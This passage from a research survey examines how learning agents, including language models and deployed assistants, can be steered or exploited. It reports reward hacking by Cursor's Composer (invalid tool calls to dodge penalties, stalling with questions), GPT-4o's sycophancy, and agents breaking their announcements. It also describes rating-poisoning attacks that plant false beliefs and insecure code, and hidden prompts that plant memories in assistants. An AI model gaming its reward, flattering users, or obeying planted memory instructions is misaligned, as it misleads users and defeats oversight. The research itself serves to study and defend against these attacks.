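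Other designs are especially worth trying on the rule that went through PSRO. The exploiters it trained against had the same inputs as the one that scored it, so it may have become better at resisting that type of exploiter than others. The results against M-FOS and SHAPER suggest that the benefit is broader, but neither trained against DUOS. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) offers a simple improvement, which is to obtain three exploiters by three different methods and report the highest of their scores. It still describes that score as a lower bound.

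Testers can also check an exploiter against policies whose exploitability they already know. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) does this in a study of auctions for a company whose true value neither bidder knows. Naboulsi made such policies by mixing equilibrium play with random bids, then trained an opponent against each one.

| Private estimates per bidder | True exploitability | Trained opponent's estimate |
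|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |

The estimates were close when exploitability was high but too low when it was small, and the errors grew as the game became more complicated. Naboulsi also doubled the opponent's training and gave it a wider network, but its scores against two weaker bidders didn't change. The same checks would work for learning rules. For example, a rule that always plays heads with 60% probability in matching pennies should score 0.2. Without such checks, DUOS's scores of 0.020 in Chicken and 0.078 in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't establish that the rule is nearly unexploitable, because scores that small could be underestimates.

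All the published scores also come from games with two actions, where five numbers describe DUOS's whole policy. The Coin Game has too many situations to describe the policy in full, so one of the exploiters in the PSRO training for that game received DUOS's action probabilities in only 16 sample situations. Lee and colleagues give no exploitability score for the Coin Game. The rule that DUOS learned there was almost identical to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it lost to both M-FOS and SHAPER.

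## Language-model agents that learn from those they deal with

Unlike DUOS's policy in a two-action game, a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights and on the text it has just read, so it wasn't obvious that an opponent could steer it the same way. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this with ShapeLLM, which adapts the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to language models.

### One language model steering another

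Both agents started as copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. In each round, an agent reads a prompt containing the payoffs and the result of the previous round, then replies with a single letter, such as C or D. The two agents learn on different schedules:

- The naive learner updates its weights after every 20-round episode, aiming to earn more per episode.
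- The shaper updates its weights only after five episodes, aiming to earn more over all five together. Its prompt also shows how often each outcome has occurred since the five episodes began.

The shaper's reward therefore depends partly on how it changes the learner. After training, each pair played another 100 games, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
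|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the last row, mutual cooperation paid the shaper 6 instead of 3, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned close to the maximum of 4, while the learner earned a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often early in training. It then cooperated much less, held that rate steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of its remaining cooperation.

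Whether the shaper exploited the learner in Chicken depends on the reference value. Without a shaper, every run settled with one driver earning 3 and the other 1, and chance decided which driver earned 3. The shaper earned 3 every time, which halved the learner's average payoff from 2 to 1. But 3 is also the Stackelberg value, so by that standard the shaper didn't exploit the learner.

Shaping helped both players in the Stag Hunt, so a defence that stopped the learner from responding to its partner would have deprived it of this gain. Similarly, in the bonus version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing only the shaper's payoffs replaced near-total exploitation with mutual cooperation.

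### Checks on the ShapeLLM results

The shaper sees more than the learner does, which might explain its success. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two naive learners and showed one of them how often each outcome had occurred in the current episode. The extra information made almost no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. But in Chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 and the other 1.38.

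That advantage came from the players' starting habits. The informed player already tended to go straight while the other swerved. Changing the letters that stood for the other player's moves also changed the starting habits, and the informed player then lost every run, earning 1.00 to the other's 3.00. A shaper trained against the same relabelled opponent earned 2.99.

The control is incomplete because the informed player's counts restarted with each episode, while the shaper's covered all five. The shaper therefore had both a longer memory and a longer-term goal, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

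The researchers also varied the prompts. When they presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. When they listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the same action about 99% of the time, and some shapers never discovered the other one. They had to add a reward for trying both actions, after which the shaper earned 3.99. Even then, one of the five Chicken runs ended with both drivers swerving.

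Shaping also worked against learners that started with different habits, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each type of learner and often adjusted its training settings, so these results are weak evidence of how a single trained shaper would do against a learner that was new to it.

The main scores have a similar limitation, because each shaper played the learner it had trained with, and Garcia Segura and colleagues report no test against a new learner and no frozen control. The scores also come from the end of training, so unlike the lifetime averages in Lee and colleagues' exploitability score, they leave out whatever the shaper gave up earlier in training.

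The matching pennies result is the hardest to interpret. A payoff of 0.99 means the shaper won about 99.5% of rounds, so the learner's moves must have been almost completely predictable. Naive learners had become predictable in this game even without a shaper, so the researchers cut the learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, which left the shaper's rate more than twice as high. An opponent that learned quickly but didn't try to steer the learner might have won many of the same rounds, but the paper doesn't test one.

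All of these experiments used one small model, two-action games and one-letter replies. Larger models might be easier or harder to steer, and agents that can talk could also bargain, threaten or mislead.

### How deployed assistants change

The naive learner in ShapeLLM changed only through updates to its weights. A deployed assistant can also change through notes it keeps between conversations and through the text of the current conversation.

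| What changes | Who can influence it | How soon behaviour changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through retraining on user data | Anyone whose conversations or ratings the developer trains on | At the next release, after hours or months | Until later training or a rollback, for all users |
| Stored memory | The user, and anyone whose text the assistant reads when it can save memories | When the assistant next retrieves the memory, perhaps weeks later | Until someone deletes the memory or it expires, usually for one user |
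| Context | Anyone who adds text to the conversation, including other agents | In the next reply | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context |

An exploiter's opportunities depend on how often the learner updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Composer model far more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it in about five hours.

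Lee and colleagues scored DUOS over a lifetime of 100 updates. A model updated every five hours would reach 100 updates in three weeks. If it were updated only five times a year, that would take 20 years, and an exploiter would have to wait months to see the effect of its actions.

### Drift that nobody intended

A model that learns from its users can get worse even when no one is trying to exploit it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

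The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

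The model had passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

Composer failed differently, by exploiting gaps in its reward. Training originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward penalised only code it had written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the reward.

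Nobody in these cases was an exploiter, because nobody chose their behaviour for its effect on the model's training. ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to answers they liked. A developer can test for drift by observing ordinary users, but an exploiter may behave in ways that those users never do.

Exploitability also affects how much a developer can rely on users to report problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating when it learns from real users, because they are trying to get work done and react badly if it fails them. Each attempt to game the reward then becomes a kind of bug report. But this depends on users reacting honestly. An exploiter would reward the behaviour it wanted to spread, so its ratings would make the problem look like an improvement.

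### Deliberate manipulation through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could deliberately change a model using only prompts and ratings. The attacker couldn't directly edit the model's answers or the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback, retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture and asked it new questions.

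In most experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The retrained model chose false statements about invented things in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the attacker's method, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 examples from the attacker and 10,000 from ordinary users, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract them. If so, millions of honest users may protect a model less than one would expect.

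The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it went back to its original answers about the invented things and the financial news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the data. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, 16% of answers contained the false claim.

Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 examples from the attacker, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge. If so, small changes of preference, such as favouring one supplier's product, would be more promising for an exploiter than outright falsehoods.

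The results also depended on the training method. A second common method produced an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although the paper describes the two methods as comparable.

Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed about the same after the attacks, so a developer who checked each new version only for lost general ability would have missed the attacks.

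These experiments covered a single round of retraining on small open models, without the filters that a commercial developer might use. The attacker didn't adjust its plan after seeing the results. The study shows that users can deliberately influence a model through ratings, but it doesn't measure exploitability, which would require knowing what the attacker gained over the model's lifetime.

Some companies train on this kind of signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on the "Love" reactions that people gave to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so a group that gave 1,000 reactions would match the number that a million replies usually receive. The researchers did not heavily filter the data and kept adversarial examples. However, they combined the reactions with two other rewards, one for helpfulness based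 on experts' preferences and one for safety, which should make it harder for reactions alone to change the model.

The best-known attack by users on a chatbot was against Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay was supposed to get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. But Tay would also repeat users' words on request, which requires no learning. This makes the attack one of the hardest to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell how many of the posts reflected something Tay had learned.

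### Planting memories

An outsider can influence one person's assistant through its stored memory, without waiting for a new version of the model. Microsoft (2026) studied links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. The prompts came from 31 companies, which had hidden them behind buttons for summarising a web page. A typical prompt was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

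All of the companies were real businesses, in industries including health and finance. They were exploiters in the sense used here, because they supplied text to change what the assistant would do later. But their method was crude, since each prompt was fixed in advance and did not depend on the assistant's earlier responses.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The study therefore shows that businesses want this kind of influence, but not how often they get it or how much they gain from it.

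A more patient attacker could use memory to change an assistant gradually. In a later article on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that an attack on an assistant without memory has to succeed in a single prompt, whereas memory allows a long delay between cause and effect. In the article's hypothetical example, an assistant reads a document containing hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message leads it to follow the instructions and save a false memory, which gives the attacker updates to the user's schedule.

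Microsoft's assistant for office software screens content before saving it and checks whether saving a memory fits what the user asked for. It also logs every change so that investigators can look for the source. The company recommends recording where each memory came from and rechecking it for relevance, age and tampering before the assistant uses it. The article gives no figures on how well these measures work.

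### Adapting within a repeated game

A language model can also adapt by responding to the history in its context, without any change to its weights or stored memory. Several studies from 2026 had language models play repeated games this way and found some adaptation, but none reports training an adversary to exploit it.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with a record of the earlier negotiations in their context. The seller had a private cost and the buyer a private budget. The researchers tried all 49 pairings of seven prompts, which told the models to be, for example, cunning, fair or desperate. In most pairings, the agent they tracked earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

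An agent that adapts this little is hard to steer, but it may still have fixed habits that an opponent can exploit. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured such habits in six newer models, using a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. It used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best move and the other half to measure the gain from that move. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

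| Model | Opponent's gain | Opponent's gain when the model has a randomiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

Access to a randomiser removed most of the weakness. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the remaining gain was indistinguishable from zero, although the uncertainty was large. These figures concern fixed choices. A model that hid them well could still be exploited by an opponent that changed what the model learned.

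Other models do change their behaviour in response to what happens. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced their moves publicly and then acted. In the Diner's Dilemma, where everyone splits the bill and so has a reason to order an expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, but only 6% of the time in the second and 12% to 28% after that. In a game where someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 went from breaking its announcement 10% of the time in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth.

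When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models consistently earned more than others. They call this exploitation and attribute it to some models treating announcements as binding while others ignored them. But the gaps appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen a result, so they can't have come from steering how the other agents learned. The gaps lasted all ten rounds, which suggests that the losing models didn't adapt enough to protect themselves.

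*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also reports slow correction of mistakes. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed strategies, seeing only the last ten of each game's 30 rounds. The researchers checked what the model believed about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning.

The model usually recognized an opponent that always cooperated and began to defect, which was the best response. It did much worse against tit-for-tat. In almost half of those rounds, it finished its reasoning with the wrong conclusion about its opponent, and in 94.6% of these cases it had earlier reached the right one. As both players' defections accumulated in the history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, so it kept defecting when cooperation would have earned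 a higher payoff.

The model also became more confident as a game went on, whether or not it was right. If other models behave similarly, an exploiter's opening moves could matter far more than its later ones, because they would set a belief that the learner seldom revisits. The ten-round memory reduces the influence of the opening moves, since after ten rounds the learner can see only their effects on later play. A test with a trained opponent could show which effect is stronger.

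*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents which update their beliefs correctly and choose actions by sampling from those beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang also ran simulations in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games, and the results matched the theory.

This offers limited protection against an exploiter. The proof requires each agent to initially give some weight to the way its opponents really play, but an exploiter could choose a strategy that the learner hadn't considered. The proof also leaves out games like rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable hurts a player most. Equilibrium play can also give players very unequal payoffs, as in Chicken.

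Making language models adapt better could make them easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini hardly improved over 20 negotiations, then added a procedure that made it improve. A second model studies the earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent. The agent then thinks of several strategies, tests each against the imitation, and uses the one that earns the most.

The procedure is based on smooth fictitious play, a version of fictitious play with added randomness. Liu and colleagues cite its no-regret guarantee and say that the randomness prevents exploitation. In simple games, however, smooth fictitious play is equivalent to follow the perturbed leader, one of the mean-based algorithms that Deng and colleagues showed how to exploit. Their attack works in general-sum games, such as negotiation. For instance, a buyer could turn down good offers in several small deals so that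 the seller, relying on its imitation of the buyer, expects stubbornness and offers a lower price in a large deal. Neither the guarantee nor the attack necessarily applies to a language model, so only an experiment could show how vulnerable the procedure is.

Weis and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, an extortion test. Both agents were small networks trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, not language models, but they note that large models also naturally learn from their context.

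## How hard it is to find the worst opponent of a learner

Every exploiter in the previous sections came from a search or training run that may have missed a stronger one. More compute can help, but finding the best exploiter can be intractable even for someone who knows exactly how the learner works. Outside opponents usually know much less, and each time they test a weakness, they may give the learner a chance to fix it.

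### How the number of strategies grows

Even if an exploiter can calculate a learner's replies in advance, n actions per round give it n<sup>T</sup> possible action sequences over T rounds, far too many to try one by one.

An exploiter can find its best play against Hedge without searching every sequence of actions. Hedge's mix of actions depends only on total payoffs, which depend on how often the exploiter has played each action, not on the order. The exploiter can therefore work backwards from the last round and store the best continuation for each set of counts, much as a computer does to find the best play against a fixed poker program.

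| Exploiter's actions | Rounds | Possible sequences | Possible counts after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 3 | 100 | about 10<sup>47.7</sup> | 5,151 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10<sup>477</sup> | 501,501 |
| 20 | 1,000 | about 10<sup>1,301</sup> | about 10<sup>40</sup> |

With three actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 168 million sets of counts over the whole game, which an ordinary computer can handle. With 20 actions, there are far too many for the shortcut to work. The shortcut also fails for learners that respond to the order of events, as most neural networks and language models do.

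### Hedge is hard to exploit optimally

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no other shortcut works in general. Their exploiter knows both players' payoffs, the number of rounds and Hedge's step size, so it can predict the learner's mix in every round. All it has to do is produce a good sequence of actions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence whose total payoff is within cT of the best one, where c is a positive constant. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T.)

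A gap of cT means that the exploiter falls short of the best possible total by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. An earlier theorem ruled out only getting within a constant of that total, and a constant shortfall is negligible per round in a long game. That theorem also concerned follow the leader, which isn't a no-regret algorithm.

The problem is trivial when the step size is zero, because the learner never changes, but it stays hard for learners that change very slowly. The theorem still holds with a step size of 1/T<sup>0.99</sup>. However, it applies in the limit as games get longer, and in a game of a million rounds, a learner with this step size would hardly learn. If one action beat another by a point in every round, the learner would end up only about three times as likely to play the better action.

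The proof turns a travelling salesman problem into a game. In this version of the problem, a road worth 1 or 2 joins every pair of cities, and the goal is to find the most valuable tour that visits each city once. The exploiter's actions are the roads, and so are most of the learner's. The game works like this:

- The learner earns 1 for choosing the same road as the exploiter, so it gradually moves to whichever road the exploiter keeps using.
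- The exploiter earns the value of the learner's road if it chooses that road or one that starts where that road ends. It therefore does well by staying one road ahead and moving on each time the learner catches up.
- Each city has two alarm actions, which earn the learner 2 whenever the exploiter enters or leaves that city. They start far behind the roads. If the exploiter uses one city too often, an alarm takes the lead, the learner switches to it, and the exploiter earns almost nothing for the rest of the game.

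The exploiter's best plan is to pass through each city once, and its payoff is nearly proportional to the value of the tour. With a step size of 1 and a million rounds, for example, the exploiter would visit 100 cities and spend 10,000 rounds on each road. An efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal plans would also find near-optimal tours, and Karpinski and Schmied had already proved that no efficient algorithm can do that unless P = NP. This version assumes that the alarms begin the game with a deficit. Assos and colleagues then remove the assumption by adding a long preparatory phase that creates the deficit.

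The gap shown in the main step of the proof is less than 0.1% of the best total, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient exploiter that always gets 99% of that total.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis rule out that possibility using a different problem, that of choosing as many points of a network as possible with no two linked. In their game, the exploiter must "activate" a point before it can "harvest" a payoff from it, and alarms cut the payoff if it activates two linked points. The bounds in their proof imply that no efficient exploiter can be sure of getting even 30% of the best possible total in these games. The absolute gap in their theorem is still small, at most about 0.02 per round in a game where the exploiter can earn up to 1. The result covers any deterministic mean-based learner that drops an action quickly enough once that action falls behind, and it holds even if the exploiter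 can randomise in every round.

### Where the search is easy

In zero-sum games, an exploiter that knows the update rule can do almost as well as possible by looking one round ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that a best response to the learner's current mixed strategy earns at least the game value in every round. Over the whole game, no strategy can beat the game value by more than the learner's total regret. In matching pennies, the standard regret bound for Hedge over 10,000 rounds is about 118, so planning further ahead could earn the exploiter at most 0.012 more per round.

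Assos and colleagues list other easy cases, including learners with a small, bounded memory and structured settings such as some auctions. Repeating the Stackelberg strategy is close to optimal against a no-swap-regret learner.

Zero-sum payoffs don't make the search easy if the exploiter has to discover the opponent's policy by playing. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) study this problem in multi-step games where the opponent's policy is fixed but can depend on everything that has happened so far, as a learning rule does. They prove that even in a game with two states and two actions per player, an efficient method for learning a best response to every such policy would also solve a problem called parity with noise.

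Parity with noise is difficult for an exploiter facing, for example, an opponent that makes its first 100 moves by tossing a coin. The opponent's next move depends on whether the number of heads in some secret subset of those tosses was odd or even, except that 10% of the time it does the opposite. An exploiter that knew the subset could predict this move 90% of the time, but one that didn't would have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets to consider. Simple algebra on a little over 100 matches would reveal the subset if there were no noise. Nobody knows an efficient method that works with the noise, and some cryptographic schemes rely on there not being one.

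If the opponent's choices depend only on the current state, the exploiter faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which can be solved efficiently. Bai and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for finding an equilibrium of these games, so learning to exploit a particular opponent can be harder than learning to play safely against all of them. However, their hardness proof needs only one family of policies whose weaknesses are hard to find, so it doesn't show that the weaknesses of the learning rules people actually use are as hard to find.

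### Hard problems and vulnerable agents

These hardness results don't protect a particular agent, because an attacker can profit without finding the best strategy. Travelling salesman problems are hard in the same worst-case sense, yet software routinely finds excellent tours. A simple two-phase plan exploits mean-based learners in the three-action game described earlier, and attackers trained with a fraction of KataGo's compute beat it, though they were far from optimal.

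The hard games are also very artificial. In Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's construction, the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and a network of 100 points becomes a game of more than 600 million rounds. The construction also requires exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier.

The results do rule out a general, efficient procedure for certifying that a learner is safe. Suppose a program could compute, to within a small error, the most that an opponent could earn in any game against any mean-based learner. In Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's games, the best payoff is over three times as high when the network has many unlinked points as when it has few, so the program could distinguish the two cases and thereby solve an NP-hard problem.

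A search that finds no strong exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and no efficient search can find the true value in every case. A developer can instead get an upper bound by choosing a learning rule with a proven limit on its swap regret. That limit follows from the design of the rule, so the developer doesn't have to search for the worst opponent.

### Exploiters that don't know the learner's payoffs

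So far, the exploiter of Hedge has known the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers an exploiter that knows only its own payoffs and that the learner has no regret. The paper gives a pair of games in which the exploiter's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. The version below sets one small constant in that example to 0.1.

| Payoff | Exploiter's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
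|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter, in both games | Top | 0 | 0 |
| | Bottom | 1 | 0.1 |
| Learner in game 1 | Top | 0 | 0.1 |
| | Bottom | 0 | 1 |
| Learner in game 2 | Top | 1 | 0 |
| | Bottom | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, the learner always prefers Right, so the exploiter's best option is Bottom and the Stackelberg value is 0.1. In game 2, the learner prefers Left whenever the exploiter plays Top more than half the time, so the exploiter can earn almost 0.5 by playing Top just over half the time.

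Suppose the learner starts by playing Right in both games. To do well in game 1, the exploiter has to play Bottom in nearly every round. But Right is also the best reply to Bottom in game 2, so the learner can keep playing Right there without regret. The exploiter then earns 0.1 per round, 0.4 less than the Stackelberg value, and sees nothing to suggest that it is in game 2.

The exploiter could play Top more often to find out. The learner guards against this by switching to an ordinary no-regret algorithm once the exploiter has played Top too often. It sets the threshold high enough that an exploiter that does well in game 1 will rarely reach it. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every exploiter there is a no-regret learner that defeats it in at least one of the two games.

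The exploiter in this result aims only for the Stackelberg value, which usually counts as zero exploitation. An opponent without information about the learner can't be sure of earning even that. If it knew the learner's payoffs, it could get arbitrarily close to that value in either game, so the difficulty is in learning the payoffs.

An approximate idea of the payoffs is enough. The exploiter needs to know roughly where the learner's best reply changes, and can then stay slightly on the safe side of that tipping point. Zhang and colleagues describe two situations in which it can find out:

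- **The learner always moves towards a better reply to the exploiter's last move, and each player has two actions.** The direction of each move shows which side of the tipping point the exploiter was on. By halving the range each time, the exploiter can locate the tipping point to within 0.001 in ten steps.
- **The learner uses an algorithm from a family that includes Hedge, and the exploiter knows its step size.** The exploiter plays each of its actions in turn and works out the learner's payoffs from the changes in its mix. If Hedge has a step size of 0.01 and one action becomes 2% more likely relative to another, it must have earned about 2 more. Noise in the updates just means that the exploiter has to repeat each action and average the results.

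Both methods require the learner's probabilities, not just the actions it draws from them. A developer testing its own agent would normally have access to these and would also know the agent's objective, so these limits apply mainly to outside attackers.

### Advice from a trained model

An attacker might replace some of this probing with a model that predicts the learner's behaviour. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* starts from a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli. Against some mean-based learners, an exploiter that doesn't know the payoffs needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with its number of actions to get close to the Stackelberg value. With a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner, the number grows only polynomially, even counting the rounds played against the simulator. For example, going from 10 actions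 to 30 would multiply the number of rounds by about a million if it doubled with every extra action, but by only 27 if it grew with the cube of the number of actions.

However, the exploiter has to trust the simulator. The paper also considers predictions of the learner's payoffs that may be wrong. It proves that no method can guarantee, in every game against every no-regret learner, that the exploiter will get close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and have no regret when it is bad.

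Checking the prediction first can work in small games. If the predicted tipping point is 70%, the exploiter can try 69% and 71% and see whether the learner responds differently. In larger games, the number of rounds needed for a check can grow with the product of the two players' numbers of actions, so checking may take as long as searching without a prediction. This is a problem for attacks like the one on human decision-makers described earlier, which trained an adversary on a model fitted to past behaviour. The attacker can find out how good such a model is only by using it on the real learner.

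### Practice games that repair the weakness

Probing can also remove the weakness the exploiter is looking for. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies an exploiter that tries out strategies in practice games, then picks one for the next game or gives up. The exploiter learns more about its strategies from each practice game, but the opponent learns from the game too.

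In their example, two players alternately remove stones from a pile, one or two at a time, and the player who removes the last one wins. A player who leaves a multiple of three can always win. The pile starts with eight stones and the opponent takes two, leaving six. The exploiter now has two strategies, and both rely on a mistake:

| Exploiter takes | Stones left | Opponent's correct reply | Opponent's mistake |
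|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Four | Take one, leaving three | Take two, leaving two for the exploiter |
| One | Five | Take two, leaving three | Take one, leaving four, from which the exploiter can leave three |

The opponent becomes less likely to make a mistake each time it reaches the same position. If the chance of a mistake starts at p and each visit multiplies it by β, the exploiter's chance of winning after n practice games with that strategy is pβ<sup>n</sup>.

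Suppose p is 0.9, β is 0.99 and the exploiter wants a strategy that wins at least 60% of the time. In 60 practice games, it wins about 41 on average, or 68%. But its chance of winning the next game is only 49%, and that chance has been below 60% since the 41st practice game. The exploiter's record looks good because most of the wins came before the opponent had learned much.

An opponent can do even more damage if it can tell when practice will end. Suppose the exploiter stops as soon as its record passes some test. The opponent sees the same record, so it can leave the weakness in place until that moment and repair it just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no rule of this kind can reliably pick a good strategy while rarely picking a bad one, so the exploiter has to use private randomness to decide when to stop.

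Their method, SPAR, keeps playing one strategy while evidence in its favour accumulates, and picks the strategy when the evidence reaches a secret random threshold. The chance of picking a strategy that has already fallen below the target is at most ε, a tolerance that the exploiter sets in advance. This guarantee assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the exploiter keeps using the same strategy. If the strategy starts at least Δ above the target q and declines slowly enough, SPAR also picks it in time with probability at least 1 − ε. The number of practice games it needs is of the order of

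$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}.$$

Lyu and Xu show that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If the opponent were known never to change, log(1/ε) would replace 1/ε. With a target of 60%, a margin of 5 percentage points and a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives 1,920 games, compared with about 290 for an unchanging opponent. The extra games are necessary because the opponent could repair the weakness at any moment. The exploiter therefore has to keep the chance of stopping at any particular moment below ε, which means spreading its possible stopping points over many games.

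The constants make the guarantee's conditions much stricter. In this example, the published settings allow up to 102,400 practice games, and the guarantee holds only if the win probability falls by no more than about 0.0000002 per game. In the stone game above, the first practice game lowers the win probability by 0.009.

Lyu and Xu also tested a version that chooses between several strategies. They used records of 21 people playing rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learned how each player tended to change moves. Starting from round 100 of each match, their procedure took over from the person and looked for a strategy that would win at least 55% of the time. It picked a strategy that still met this target in 8.8% of replays when it had 80 more rounds, but in only 1.6% when it had 200. The larger budget led it to spend 32 rounds instead of 2 on its first screening test, which gave the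 bot more time to adapt. A standard statistical test did worse, succeeding in 4.8% of replays with 80 rounds and in none with 200.

Another experiment replayed recorded attacks in which coding agents had made unauthorised changes to a firewall. The simulated defender tightened its checks on a task after a second warning about it. For one set of attacks and a target of 90%, 92.5% of the procedure's picks still met the target, compared with 45.2% for the standard test. But the procedure made no pick in most replays, so it picked a strategy that met the target in only 7.7% of all replays.

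These exploiters are simple because each candidate strategy is a fixed way to play a single game and the opponent's learning can only hurt them. An exploiter like SHAPER is designed to change the learner and benefit from the change. But the learner's changes are still a problem if SHAPER has to practise on its actual target, since a failed attempt leaves the learner in a different state for the next one.

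### Copying and resetting the learner

A tester with a copy of the learner can avoid most of this problem by saving the learner's state, playing a game, restoring the state and playing again. In the stone game, 1,000 games from the same starting point would measure the 90% win rate to within about one percentage point, and the opponent would not have improved by the end. M-FOS and SHAPER trained in a similar way, with a fresh learner for each run. An outside attacker can do the same if the learner's weights and update procedure are public.

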